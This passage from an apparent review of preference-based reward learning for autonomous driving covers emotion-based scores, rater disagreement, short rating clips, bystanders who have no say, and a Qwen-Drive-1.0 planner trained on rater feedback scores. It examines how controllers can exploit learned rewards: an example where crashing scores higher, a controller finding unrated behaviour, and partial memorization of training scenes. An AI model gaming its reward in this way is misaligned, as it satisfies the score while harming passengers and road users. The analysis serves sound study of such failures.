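Alice's emotion score is better for the fast drive no matter how sick she feels. A controller can therefore satisfy her stated preference while her motion sickness gets worse, and collecting more of her choices wouldn't reveal the problem. A designer who thinks she would regret the trip needs to limit sickness separately or ask her again afterwards.

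Mo and colleagues tested each passenger at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness, and the average emotion score improved in seven of the nine cases. They acknowledge that the method has difficulty with preferences like Zoey's, which change abruptly at a threshold, because a weighted sum of smooth costs can only approximate the jump. The full system had no collisions, and the safety check intervened in 1.6 per cent of the frames during learning.

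The experiment shows that a controller can often learn a preference that its input contains, but an emotion monitor may not supply the right input. A passenger might look tense because of a work call, or cheerful because of a conversation, and the controller would treat both expressions as reactions to the driving.

### When raters disagree

If 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, the fitted score for A is higher than the score for B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A controller that maximizes the score then chooses A every time, so the 40 per cent who prefer B never get it. Using a separate objective for each person can solve this for passengers who travel alone, but not at a junction, where everyone shares the same signal.

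Disagreement about driving may be manageable, since participants in Chang and colleagues' study of ranked rules usually agreed with the majority. But researchers often remove difficult cases before measuring agreement, as Song and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues did. Removing these cases makes the labels more consistent and is reasonable if the two options are equivalent, but it hides a conflict that the controller will still have to resolve if people have strong, opposite preferences.

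Song and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure agreement between raters, so we can't tell how many of DriveCritic's disagreements with the annotator are mistakes rather than judgements another person might share.

### What a short clip leaves out

DriveJudge's annotators labelled two-second windows, DriveCritic's paths last four seconds, and each C²T caption describes a single moment. People can recognize a dangerous manoeuvre in a few seconds, but many outcomes take longer to appear. For example, a signal that stops traffic for pedestrians lengthens the queue at first, and its benefit comes later.

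A score fitted to people's judgements of single moments, then added up over time, can also reward a controller for staying in a fairly good state when it should be finishing the task. Some of the hand-written rewards in Booth and colleagues' study have the same problem.

Comparing clips of equal length also leaves the overall level of the reward undetermined. Suppose the fitted reward is −0.5 for each step of careful driving and −0.7 for each step of careless driving. Adding 1 to both gives 0.5 and 0.3, which predict the same choices between 40-step clips. But if a crash ends a run after ten careful steps, the original rewards total −5 for that run and −20 for 40 careful steps, so crashing scores higher. With 1 added, the totals are 5 and 20, so crashing scores lower.

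Comparing longer drives helps with delayed effects. Mo and colleagues use drives of up to 60 seconds, and when a collision ends one early, they scale its penalties up to the full length so that crashing doesn't lower the total. Longer drives take more of a rater's time, though, and each comparison still produces only one choice.

### People who have no say

A passenger's preferences don't represent those of a cyclist beside the car. The highway controller's fixed penalty for collision risk and its safety check give other road users some protection, but neither accounts for the fright of being passed too closely. Giving the passenger more control over the objective could make this problem worse.

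Raters who watch from outside the car can take other people into account. In one drive that DriveJudge's annotators labelled unreasonable, the car crept too close to pedestrians during a right turn. This is a good reason to have outside observers judge safety and courtesy, and to let passengers choose between comfort and speed. But observers can only consider people they can see. Residents who live with the noise of a busy road don't appear in a two-second clip, so a city would have to consult them separately or set a limit on their behalf.

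### Training on people's ratings

A controller trained on a learned score can find behaviour that nobody has rated. Sun and colleagues leave the use of DriveJudge as a reward to future work, but some evidence already exists about a simpler measure, Waymo's rater feedback score.

Experts rated several possible paths for each scene in Waymo's benchmark. The benchmark compares a planner's path with these, allowing a larger difference at higher speeds, and gives it the rating of the closest match. A planner can therefore get a high rating without copying what the human driver did. Song and colleagues criticize the lack of a public scoring guide, which makes it unclear what separates a 7 from an 8.

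*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained its planner using these ratings as a reward in 479 scenes. The training also rewarded paths close to the recorded drive and used the PDM Score as a reward in 15,000 NAVSIM scenes. The table compares the planner before and after this training. The last four rows come from 916 scenarios in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
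| Rater feedback score, scenes used in training | 7.95 | 8.45 |
| Rater feedback score, held-out scenes | 7.78 | 7.91 |
| Average distance from the recorded path over 5 seconds, scenes used in training (m) | 2.31 | 1.27 |
| The same distance, held-out scenes (m) | 2.65 | 2.67 |
| Drives that left the road | 24% | 12% |
| Drives with a close encounter, whoever caused it | 38% | 41% |
| Drives with a close encounter the car caused | 12% | 11% |
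| Progress along the route | 54% | 48% |

In the scenes used for training, the planner scored 8.45 and the human drivers' own paths scored 8.13. This doesn't show that the planner drives better than people, and *Qwen-Drive-1.0* doesn't claim that it does. The paper notes that the planner had trained on the ratings for those same scenes. Experts also sometimes preferred another path to the one the driver took, so a planner can score above 8.13 by learning which path they liked best.

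On held-out scenes, the score rose by 0.13, about a quarter of the gain in the training scenes. Some of the improvement carried over to new situations, which is encouraging for training on ratings. But the distance from the recorded path nearly halved in the training scenes and hardly changed in the held-out ones, which suggests that the planner partly memorized the training scenes. Training also used all three rewards together, so the ratings may not explain all of the held-out gain.

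Designers can limit how far a controller exploits a learned score by penalizing departures from familiar behaviour, or by collecting new judgements as the behaviour changes. They can also keep some hand-written rules, as in C²T's safety mask. They also need to test the finished controller on measures outside its reward, as the AlpaSim results show. After training, the car left the road half as often, but it made less progress and had slightly more close encounters overall, so someone still has to decide whether it drives better.
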